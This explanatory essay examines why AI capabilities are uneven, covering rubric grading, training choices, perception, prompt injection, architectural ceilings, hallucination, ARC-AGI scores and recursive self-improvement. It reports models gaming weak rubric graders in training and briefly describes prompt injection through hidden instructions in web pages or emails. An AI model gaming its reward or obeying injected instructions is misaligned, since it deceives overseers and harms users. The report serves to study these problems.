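Developers can also make an open-ended task partly checkable. They write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, and have a language model tick off the ones an answer meets. If the criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets the first and last, the reward is 7/10. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that checklists written for each instruction make models follow instructions much more reliably.

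The method's weakness is that the model learns to do whatever the grader rewards. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions, using either a weaker or a stronger grader. Three leading models then rechecked the criteria on which the trained model had newly earned credit. Over the medical training, the share of these new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. A typical grading error was to give full credit for a criterion that required two things when the answer contained only one.

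A better grader therefore fixes much of the problem, and developers can buy one. But it can't fix a bad rubric. Even when a model was trained with the stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred its answers, while judges who didn't use the rubric preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

Researchers are working on both weaknesses. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to score well with a fixed template. *RARE* (2026) is among the methods that rewrite the criteria as the model's answers change. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) turns an open-ended task into a game with a secretly assigned spy. The players vote on who the spy is, and a program can check the votes because the game assigned the role. Winning such games does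 not prove that a model also does the original task well.

Spending money can probably remove this cause wherever experts recognise good work quickly. It helps much less with strategy or a new diet, where even experts have to wait for the result before they can judge the work.

### What developers choose to train

Many checkable tasks are never included in training. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, attributes the unevenness to both what is verifiable and what AI companies care about. For example, he says GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5 because someone at OpenAI had added a large amount of chess data, though some people took the improvement as a sign of general progress.

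OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) confirms part of this. GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, but only those between players rated 1800 or higher, a strong club standard. However, one version of GPT-3.5, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, played at a rating of about 1800, much better than GPT-4. This undercuts Karpathy's account of a jump between generations, but it supports his broader point, since a generally weaker model could be the stronger chess player.

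Benchmarks also influence what developers choose to train models on. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that AI companies have teams that do nothing but produce new training environments. He suspected that these teams take inspiration from the tests on which the company wants its next model to look good. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. He and Patel agreed that a second student, who practises for only 100 hours and also does well, would probably have the better career.

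Sutskever attributes the unevenness to training aimed at tests and to models generalising dramatically worse than people. The second matters more, because training aimed at tests would do little harm if the skills spread to related tasks. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, code scores jumped after maths training, which is some evidence against a strict version of his claim about generalisation. It doesn't refute him, because the experiment used a small model near the start of its training, when many easy gains remain, while he was describing models that had already been trained extensively.

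Some unevenness comes from product decisions rather than training. Willison (2026) points out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than the one people used for coding. Someone who heard it get an easy question wrong and then read about AI solving hard problems was comparing two different systems.

Spending money removes this cause almost by definition, one gap at a time. Each gap is also getting cheaper to close. *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains agents to operate computer programs, automates the writing of practice tasks because writing them by hand is expensive. Every task comes with a small checking program that must return 0 in the starting state and 1 in a correctly finished one. A checker can pass both tests and still misjudge an unusual solution, so a second stage tries to make the checkers fail.

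### Knowledge that isn't in the prompt

A codebase is ideal material for a language model because it is already text. Toner contrasts it with the job of a colleague who manages her research centre's finances. The colleague has to use several awkward university portals, know which guidance is out of date, know whom to call when a form doesn't work, and stay on good terms with those people so that they will help.

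A bigger model would still lack information about which of Georgetown's documents is out of date. An agent with access to the portals and email might find out, as a new employee would, but the employee would also remember the answer the following week. The numbers adjusted in training normally stay fixed once a model is deployed, so the agent would need notes or other stored memory to do the same. Sutskever similarly said that people have far less knowledge than models and rely on learning as they go.

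The evidence here is mostly anecdotal, and some of it applies to people too, including the newcomers METR timed. A failure to catch up after weeks on the job would count against models, but ordinary benchmarks don't test for that.

Toner expects that if someone built a system to handle Georgetown's finances, the next university would have to start again. An alternative is to change the workplace. Karpathy built an app that illustrates restaurant menus and found writing the code easier than connecting the payments, logins and domain settings. He wants companies to write their documentation and interfaces for agents. That would work, but much of the effort would fall on the organisations that use AI, and they won't all make it at the same time.

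### Perception and physical experience

Sutskever calls pretraining data the world as people have projected it onto text. People seldom write down what anyone in the room can see, which may be one reason models are much better at facts than at keeping track of objects. The leading models of 2024 could answer about half of a set of PhD-level science questions, but in Toner's example they struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

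Poor perception can also look like a different problem. In AI Village, a project that gives models computers and open-ended goals, Gemini ran an online shop and wrote that the publish button was broken. The button worked, but Gemini had been clicking in the wrong place.

Scale and training have improved perception a lot. GPT-6 Astra judged distances better than people on *FlowBench*, but pictures still cause most of the errors in Google's exam of easy questions.

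Hands-on experience is harder to supply. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds parts, works out why they don't quite fit, and once taped a takeaway container to the apparatus. She doubts that an AI without decades of such tinkering could advise him, even over a video call, as well as an experienced colleague could. But some of that disadvantage comes from working remotely. A reader of the talk had taught an electronics lab over Zoom and found it nearly impossible.

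Robots can already run some kinds of materials research, mixing a compound and measuring its properties. But a developer can run a million attempts at a coding problem overnight and can't run nearly that many chemistry experiments, so physical work also fails Karpathy's requirement that practice be fast. Buying more lab benches allows more experiments at once, but doesn't make each experiment faster.

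### People who want the model to fail

A scientist using AI for research has no reason to trick it, but an AI customer-service agent on the open web deals with people who do, and a military system faces an adversary with a large budget. Toner says that models have become somewhat harder to manipulate, but that someone willing to put in the effort can still do it. One common method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read.

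Rare errors matter more when an attacker is looking for them. Suppose a model mishandles one message in a thousand. Ordinary users would hardly notice. But if the failures are independent, an attacker who tries a thousand different messages has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the model mishandles, and one may be enough.

Better training lowers the error rate, but attackers can make more attempts and use AI to write them, so scale alone won't remove this cause of unevenness. Developers can limit the damage by restricting what an agent may do without approval, although that also makes the agent less useful. So the same model could be excellent in a laboratory but unsafe to leave in charge of a shop's inbox.

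### Training as a limited budget

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, try to describe the effect of training choices with a theorem. They propose that every training step moves the network a certain distance, and that this movement is divided among its abilities.

At step t, training moves the network by a step size η multiplied by the gradient g, the direction and size of the adjustment. Shu and Wei measure how strongly that movement pushes each ability and divide by the total push on all abilities. This gives ability i a share Eᵢ, and the shares add up to 1. Over the whole of training, the budget B and the part of it that goes to ability i are

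B = Σ η‖g‖  and  Wᵢ = Σ η‖g‖Eᵢ

so the Wᵢ add up to B. The theorem says that, apart from small errors, the gain Gᵢ in each ability satisfies

Gᵢ ≥ αWᵢ,  while the gains together satisfy  ΣGᵢ ≤ βB

The argument assumes that abilities change smoothly as the network changes, that no training step makes any of them worse, and that each unit of budget always yields between α and β units of improvement. If the total budget is fixed and one ability gets more of it, the average guaranteed gain for the others must fall. For example, with α = 1, a budget of 100 spread evenly over ten abilities guarantees each a gain of 10. If maths gets 55, the other nine are guaranteed an average gain of 5.

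Most of this follows from the decision to make the shares add up to 1. The theorem limits only the gains guaranteed to the other abilities, which may gain more. Shu and Wei accept that when two abilities rely on the same underlying skills, training one can improve the other.

They also claim that an uneven budget guarantees uneven gains, which doesn't follow from their assumptions. If α is 1 and β is 2, an ability that receives 10 units of budget at the lower rate gains 10, and so does an ability that receives 5 units at the higher rate.

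Shu and Wei ran no experiments, but Yin and colleagues' results bear on the theory. When they replaced half of the maths prompts with chat and kept the same reward model, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.3 to 54.0, while the maths score only slipped from 78.8 to 78.6. Maths therefore kept almost all of its gain from training. Either the two abilities share a lot, or maths had already gained most of what it could from such a short run. Their experiments also contradicted the assumption that training never makes an ability worse. Training the same base model to copy 5,000 sample conversations, without any reinforcement learning, cut its maths score from 71.6 to 46.2.

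For large models, the theory suggests that extra training won't even out abilities if developers keep dividing it the same way. It can't predict how large the remaining gaps will be. More training divided the same way would still improve the weak abilities, perhaps enough for most uses.

### A patchy skill underneath

Unevenness can also arise within a single task. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) studied this with a game simple enough that every right answer is known. In each round, a small network sees four weights placed in five slots. A high total in the first slot turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. The switch changes the odds of what comes next, and the network has to predict those odds. To do this reliably, it must judge the first slot's total correctly and remember whether the switch is on, but nobody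 trains it to add.

Tsiokos then tested whether a simple classifier could read the totals from the network's internal activity. For the first slot, it succeeded on 97% to 98% of boards, up from 26% to 37% before training. For the other four slots, which don't affect the prediction, its success rate fell from about 30% to between 5% and 10%. In another version of the game, all five slots affected the prediction, and the totals for all five became readable.

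The predictions were almost perfect on average but could be badly wrong. On some sequences that Tsiokos constructed, the predicted odds were off by about 0.25, the full difference between the right odds with the switch on and with it off. In a later set of runs, he found that 433 of the 473 boards that three networks misread had a first-slot total close to a cutoff between low, middling and high, although such boards make up less than 4% of all boards.

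The patchy addition explains only some of the failures. Of 42 failed sequences from those later runs, 20 coincided with a misread board and 3 seemed to involve the network's memory. Tsiokos couldn't explain the other 19.

He also trained networks to both report the totals and make predictions. They got all five totals right on about 80% of boards, yet they misread more boards when predicting than networks trained on prediction alone. Feeding the reported totals into the prediction cut the misreads by a factor of 1.3 to 17, depending on the run and on whether the part of the network that reported the totals was still training. The networks had been computing the totals but not using them well to predict, so more practice at adding would not have fixed the problem.

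Skills were also easy to lose. Tsiokos took networks that added perfectly and gave them a single training update aimed only at prediction. In three runs, the networks then got 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test cases right.

The networks had about 40,000 adjustable numbers, compared with billions in a language model, and Tsiokos ran each condition only three times. The networks also learned one narrow game, while pretraining makes a language model use the same skills in many different ways. The version with five useful slots suggests that such variety would make the underlying skills less patchy. The drop in maths that Yin and colleagues found after training on conversations may be a larger example of a lost skill, although they didn't look for the cause. The warning about measurement still applies to language models. A low average error, or evidence that a model has some piece of knowledge, doesn't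 show that it will use that knowledge when it needs to.

### Will the causes last?

Toner accepts that AI could eventually beat people at most or all things, and that it could be very disruptive long before then. She objects to people who extend a smooth curve of AI progress to its end and ignore what happens on the way. She compares the process to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box. The temperature will even out in the end, but for a long time the box contains swirls of both, which affect anything inside it.

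Karpathy replies that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, at least by having a panel of language models judge the work. He complains that models write bloated code and can't simplify it, but he sees no fundamental obstacle to fixing this and thinks AI companies just haven't trained them to do better yet. Evidence since Toner's talk supports him on many individual tasks, such as exploring unfamiliar games.

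But fixing one task at a time doesn't improve the others. Models used to miscount the letters in "strawberry", and developers fixed this. By April 2026 Karpathy had a new example. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, some of the best models recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. If models generalise as poorly as Sutskever thinks, people will keep finding such failures for as long as they look. Each will probably be rarer and less important than the last, because developers fix the most serious failures first.

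The two sides are also partly talking about different things. Karpathy is mainly talking about how well models do their weakest tasks, which developers can improve wherever they have a reason to. Toner is talking about the gap between those tasks and the ones models do best, which can persist even as the weakest improve. On desk work with quick feedback, the weakest tasks are improving fast enough that the gap may soon matter little to most users. Toner's argument is much stronger for work that depends on slow physical trials, results that take years to arrive, or withstanding an opponent who adapts.

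## Whether the architecture sets a ceiling

Extra training can fix a weak spot only if the network can learn the missing skill. Some critics argue that language models can't learn some important skills, however much data, computing power or training they get, because their architecture sets a ceiling on their ability. That architecture is nearly always the transformer, a network that passes text through a fixed stack of layers and produces one token at a time.

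In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) compares this claim with the observation that nobody can reach the Moon by building taller towers or better hot-air balloons. Physics explains why towers and balloons fail, but Carlini, a computer scientist who was about to join Anthropic, knew of no such law for language models. He knew only of limits that people had been sure the models wouldn't pass. He still expected something to hinder exponential growth eventually, but said he had no idea what.

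An insurmountable ceiling would have to hold for every training method, including those nobody has tried, and for every system anyone could build around the network. It would also have to be a limit that people don't share. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. This limits language models, but mathematicians have no general method either, so it gives people no advantage.

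The proposed ceilings also differ in what they limit. A limit on expressive power means that no setting of the network's adjustable numbers would let it do the task. A limit on learning means that a good setting exists but training can't find it. A limit on reliability means that the system can do the task, but not dependably enough to be useful. The strongest proofs concern expressive power, while most of the failures critics point to look like problems of learning or reliability.

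### What one pass can compute

Each layer of a transformer works only with the results of the layers below it. A network with 80 layers can do a huge number of calculations side by side, but only about 80 rounds of them in sequence before it produces a token. Some problems need more rounds as they get longer, so any transformer that answers them immediately will get some of the long ones wrong.

In one puzzle, the task is to work out where five cups end up after a list of instructions for rearranging them. The obvious method is to follow the instructions one at a time. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies a version with 60 possible arrangements, where a guess is right one time in 60. It shows that once the list is long enough, a transformer that runs only a fixed number of times does no better than guessing, however it was trained.

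TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) reviews proofs that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in this class. Computer scientists commonly conjecture that the cup problem lies outside it.

For a bare network that has to answer at once, this is a true ceiling, and no training method can lift it. But it doesn't cover every surrounding system, and the way around it is already in daily use. The model can write down where the cups are after each instruction. Every token it writes goes back in as input, so a longer written answer gives it more rounds of calculation. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds:

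| Written steps, for an input of length n | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Slightly more at most, and still not whether one place in a network of one-way streets can be reached from another |
| Proportional to n | Any problem that requires remembering only a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is also a fixed power of n |

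He and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers on the cup problem. Those that learned to write out the running result solved every length tested, from 8 to 128 instructions, but could only guess when the researchers erased what they had written. Networks that answered at once got worse as the lists grew, though deeper ones stayed accurate on longer lists. Erasing the written work of larger open models also lowered their accuracy, by 52 to 82 percentage points on two maths benchmarks. But nobody knows how much sequential work those benchmarks need, and a model trained to reason in writing may simply be bad at answering without it.

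Real models can also read only a limited amount of text at once. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) points out that a model with a maximum input length is equivalent to a machine with a fixed number of states, and that an external memory removes this restriction. The memory can be simple. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) analyses a method in which the model regularly replaces its working with a summary and continues from there. The text it must read at once then grows with the workspace that the problem needs, not with the number of steps. Brösamle and Eckstein also trained small models to solve Sudokus by trial and backtracking. Models that wrote summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept all their working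 failed once that working passed a certain length.

A language model with unlimited text as memory can compute anything that is computable. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, proved this for Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They started with a simple computer that can run any program by following 1,857 rules. At each step, it reads two symbols from the front of a string and adds one or two to the end. They used an automated search to find a prompt that made the model apply every rule correctly. Because they had also removed the randomness from the model's output, it will apply the rules correctly every time. Chaining its outputs together therefore lets the model run any program too.

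Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that inherent computational limits can't explain why language models fail on easy tasks. That follows, but it is a weaker result than it sounds. Networks with random, untrained numbers passed the same test once the researchers had trained a translation between the machine's symbols and the network's. A printed table of the 1,857 rules would also pass if a person applied them. Universality therefore can't be what distinguishes a good model from a useless one.

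So the proofs rule out a ceiling on what the whole system can express, but they don't establish what it can learn through training. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) criticizes many earlier proofs for relying on extremely precise settings of the network without asking whether it could learn them. Brösamle and Eckstein also warn that transformers are hard to train even on some simple machines with few states.

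### Errors that multiply

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that models which write one token at a time are doomed on long answers. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, set out his reasoning. Suppose that a model has a chance e of going wrong at each step, that its errors are independent, and that it never recovers from one. An answer of n steps is then right with probability

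(1 − e)ⁿ

which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 100 steps is right 37% of the time. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises that to 90%, but at 1,000 steps it is back to 37%.

The arithmetic is correct, so a reply has to reject a premise. Arbuzov and colleagues reject the premise that every token matters equally. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context, and propose that errors on the rest are rare and mostly harmless. But if a fixed share of tokens is critical, the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length, only more slowly. A 1,000-token answer with 90 critical tokens and a 1% error rate on each would be right about 40% of the time. The decline is slower than exponential only if the number of critical tokens grows more slowly than the answer. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest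 that it does, but they haven't measured it.

The premise that models never recover is much weaker. A model can write that its last step was wrong and redo it, and an agent can delete a faulty file. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still describes an early mistake as something the model can't roll back, which is true in the literal sense that a token stays in the text once the model has written it. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) gives bounds for a model that has to continue from its own mistakes. If ε is the average error per step, the total over T steps lies between εT, when mistakes cause no later errors, and a multiple of εT² in the worst case. The bounds alone don't determine where in that range a model falls.

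Checking changes the sum even more. Suppose that a checker catches a share c of the wrong steps, never rejects a right one, and sends back whatever it rejects. The chance that an accepted step is wrong then falls from e to

e(1 − c) / (1 − ec)

With e at 1% and c at 99%, about one accepted step in 10,000 is wrong, so the system can take about a hundred times as many steps as it could without a checker before its chance of complete success drops to 37%. With a perfect checker, that chance doesn't drop as the number of steps grows, and the only extra work is redoing about one step in a hundred.

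The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example. If Claude had written its 17 million lines without checking, it would have needed an error rate of about one line in 25 million to have an even chance of getting every line right. No model is anywhere near that accurate. Because Lean rejected the wrong steps, the accuracy Claude needed did not depend on the proof's length.

LeCun's formula still roughly fits work that agents do without a perfect checker. If an agent ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, measured in human working time, a 50% time horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 5 hours, fairly close to the 4 hours estimated for Claude Mythos Preview. But the architecture doesn't fix the hourly risk, which fell by a factor of roughly 180 on METR's tasks in the three years between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. There would be a ceiling only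 if something stopped the risk from falling further, and the formula gives no reason to expect that.

### Unavoidable hallucination

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proved that no language model can be free of them. The paper treats a model as a program that turns questions into answers, and counts any answer that differs from the true one as a hallucination.

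The proof starts with a list of models, h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and a list of questions. It then defines an imaginary truth in which the right answer to the first question is anything other than h₁'s answer, the right answer to the second is anything other than h₂'s, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question, and in a refined version of the proof, each is wrong about infinitely many.

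The proof meets the requirement that a ceiling hold for every training method, but it doesn't meet the requirement that the ceiling leave people unaffected. It applies to any computer program, and would also apply to a person whose answers a computer could simulate. The imaginary truth may also be unrelated to the questions people ask.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains more about the mistakes real models make. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. This result comes from the statistics of learning to imitate text and doesn't depend on the transformer architecture.

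It applies to a model that answers from memory and always answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid hallucinating by looking up what it can, calculating what it can, and replying "I don't know" to everything else. They blame benchmarks for discouraging this. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer costs nothing, a model should always guess. They propose announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With t at 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is right with probability p expects

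p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

points from answering. That is positive only if p is above 0.9, and below that the model does better to abstain.

Abstaining removes false statements but adds no knowledge, and it works only if the model can tell how likely it is to be right. Once an agent with tools recognises that it doesn't know something, though, it can try to find out. Models that have to answer from memory will probably keep making mistakes about rare facts, but neither theorem shows that a system that can check and abstain must do worse than a person.

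### Learning from little, and learning on the job

The argument about learning is harder to answer. People pick up a new skill from a few examples and keep it, whereas a language model needs vast amounts of text, and its weights normally stay fixed after training. Most jobs require learning along the way. If this is right, and no training method or surrounding system can change it, language models will fall short of people in most jobs however large they get.

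Several well-known researchers have defended versions of this view. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently someone acquires new skills, so a large stock of existing skills doesn't count as intelligence. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told Patel in 2025 that language models imitate what people write and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. His complaint resembles Sutskever's about poor generalisation. Patel himself compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After every mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes better instructions for the next one, but nobody learns to play that way, however good the instructions become.

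Chollet's tests measure part of this. In one of them, ARC-AGI-2, a system has to work out the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reported a top competition score of 24%. A year later, four teams passed 85% and the winner reached 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games with no instructions, looked much harder. Chollet (2026) reported in March that people could solve every game, while leading AI systems scored below 1%. The scoring exaggerated the gap. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, each level's score is found by dividing the human's number of actions by the AI's and squaring the result. A system that solved a level in ten times as many actions as a good human player would therefore score 1%. But the models did have a real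 weakness. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, they correctly noticed what a single move did but then based a false theory of the whole game on it.

Nine months later the results looked like this:

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.26% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
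| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

The last two columns have caused a dispute. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the near-perfect result to OpenAI's software. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's software returns the model's earlier reasoning to it and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these features switched on.

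These features contain no information about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer but rules out software written for the test. That distinction is sensible, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

The scores partly support Patel. A model that could keep only its notes did much worse than one that kept its reasoning, as his saxophone example would lead one to expect. But much of the shortfall came from software that discarded what the model had worked out, and general memory features fixed this without changing the network's weights.

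Before launching its games, ARC Prize expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people, even when they solved the games. With the memory features, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the median player. It was sample-efficient in a new game, but it had already trained on far more text than anyone could read. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while human participants earned roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

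Some of the improvement may also come from practice on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. On one game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. These results are consistent with training on similar games, although they can't show what training data Anthropic used.

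A related argument is that models only match patterns, because they solve one version of a problem and fail another with the same structure. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave everyday questions of this kind to 142 people and 46 models. In one, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Does the soup get warmer or colder? Many people get this wrong, although they do well when the soup is on the stove. People averaged 71% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. A second group of people, given another try at questions they had missed, tended to repeat their errors. If this kind of inconsistency proved that a system can't reason, it would prove the same about people. But the models whose errors most resembled people's weren't the strongest ones, so the shared pattern explains little about how the best models fail.

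None of this tests learning over months. An ARC-AGI-3 game is short, its rules never change and it has a definite end, which is part of why ARC Prize doesn't call GPT-6 Astra's result general intelligence. For longer work, developers are building larger memories. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the 2026 competition's paper track by giving a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and letting it search that record with code. It is still an open question whether a system like that could learn a job as a new employee does. This kind of learning is the best remaining candidate for a ceiling on language models as developers build them today.

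### What the mathematics of 2026 tests

Lewandowski and colleagues list papers from 2023 to 2025 in which researchers concluded that language models couldn't plan, reason mathematically, explore an unfamiliar setting, or correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Some of these conclusions were about the models of the day rather than every future one. Carlini adds the more basic claim that models can't create new knowledge, which he thought might be the last barrier to hold.

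The claims about mathematical reasoning and new knowledge have proved false as general claims about systems built on language models. Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 1970s problem in graph theory, the study of networks of points and lines. The conjecture is that in any network that cutting a single line would not disconnect, one can choose closed loops that together use every line exactly twice. The models had no existing proof of either result to copy. They may have recombined known ideas, as most human mathematics does, and Carlini admits that he can't define "new" precisely enough to settle whether the results qualify. The claims about planning and exploration also proved false when models began solving ARC-AGI-3.

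A checker can reject bad steps but can't suggest good ones, so it couldn't have chosen the intermediate results that led to the Riemann hypothesis. By Alpöge's account, Claude came to do much of the choosing. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, Anthropic later used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines. That removed more than 99% of what Claude had written, which counts against Karpathy's complaint that models write bloated code and can't simplify it.

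These successes don't test the claim about self-correction without outside feedback, because Lean provided feedback on every step. They also don't show that models are reliable. Suppose a system finds a valid proof of some step once in a thousand attempts. With a checker and 3,000 independent attempts, it has a 95% chance of finding one. Without a checker, a user who accepts its first answer will get an invalid proof 999 times in a thousand. Published proofs can therefore refute the claim that models can never do something, but not the claim that they can't do it dependably.

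Mathematicians also posed both problems long before computers could help with them. Asking a question worth a century of work is a different skill from answering it, and so is inventing the concepts needed to state it. The ARC Prize team calls this the "invention gap" and plans to test it with ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. The proofs also don't show whether sceptics are right to doubt that language models can stop hallucinating about rare facts or learn over months.

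### What "language-model-based" would still mean

Most of the replies above rely on something besides the bare network, such as written steps, a proof checker, a search engine or a memory. Critics can fairly ask how much developers may add before the system is no longer based on a language model. One way to answer is to change one part at a time. Restoring GPT-6 Astra's earlier reasoning raised its score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%, so the surrounding software matters a lot. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with the same kinds of features. If a weaker model makes the whole system much worse, the system is still based on the model in any useful sense. However, a high score doesn't always come from a large language model. Faisal mentions a network with only 76 million adjustable numbers, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public version of ARC-AGI-2.

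A harder case would be if learning on the job required a network whose weights keep changing as people use it. Sutton and Patel would then have been right about current models. Developers could still build the new component into the next Claude or GPT, and most users would hardly notice the difference. A forecast therefore depends less on whether today's design has a ceiling than on how long it would take to find that component.

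A ceiling would produce a plateau, but short plateaus are common. The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed below 1% from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, then GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% three months later. Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the trend pointed to saturation by the end of the year. With memory features switched on, models saturated the benchmark by September.

It would be much stronger evidence of a ceiling if scores on something most people learn in days stayed flat for several model generations, despite developers' hard work on it, training many times larger, and better memory and tools. To test learning on the job, researchers could give an agent and a new employee the same work for three months. If the employee kept improving while the agent stopped after the first week, and this recurred with each new model and every kind of memory, the result would be hard to explain without a ceiling.

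Carlini asks people who believe in a fundamental limit to say in advance what a model would have to do to change their minds. Optimists could likewise say how many years without progress would change theirs. Both sides have a chance to do this with ARC-AGI-4 before anyone has seen a score.

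## What a closed self-improvement loop is and how much of it exists

The idea that machines could take over their own improvement is older than language models. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. His argument has four steps:

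1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

Good's definition implies that the machine would be a better designer than people, but it doesn't imply an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first successor gains 10 points on some scale of ability, the next gains 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, yet the total gain never reaches 20 points. Good's argument also needs the premise that the gains don't shrink too quickly. He also treated designing a machine as equivalent to having one, but a new AI model needs chips, electricity and months of training as well as a design.

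Good's definition also includes abilities that the loop doesn't need. A system that can't count coffee mugs might still do AI research. A system might also be far better than people at nearly all of AI research and still be held back by one part that it does badly. Good assumed a machine with no weak spots, so his argument doesn't establish what an uneven one would do.

### From assistance to a closed loop

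People now call the process recursive self-improvement (RSI), but they use the term for very different degrees of automation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) uses it for AI that helps develop more capable AI, which can then contribute to further advances. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses it only for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human intervention. The leading AI companies already have AI that meets the looser definition, but none has a system that meets the stricter one.

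A more useful way to classify AI's role in research is by what people still have to do. Suppose a company wants to know whether a different mixture of training data would produce a better model. If AI only assists, a researcher thinks of the mixture, has the AI write the code, and interprets the results. If AI completes whole research tasks, the researcher gives it the question, then decides whether to believe the answer and what to ask next. If AI ran the process, it would choose the questions, divide the computing power among them and decide what goes into the next model, while people approved the major decisions. In a closed loop, no step would need human input or approval, and each new model would take over the work from the one before.

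A self-improvement loop is closed if it doesn't have to wait for a person. It is still closed if an engineer supervises a training run and can halt it, as long as the run doesn't need the engineer's approval. A company could also keep a human step that its AI no longer needs. OpenAI, for example, admits that it has no safe way to reach full recursive self-improvement yet and wants people to stay in control of the work, according to Help Net Security. A loop that is open only because of policy could close much faster than one that is open because the AI can't do the work.

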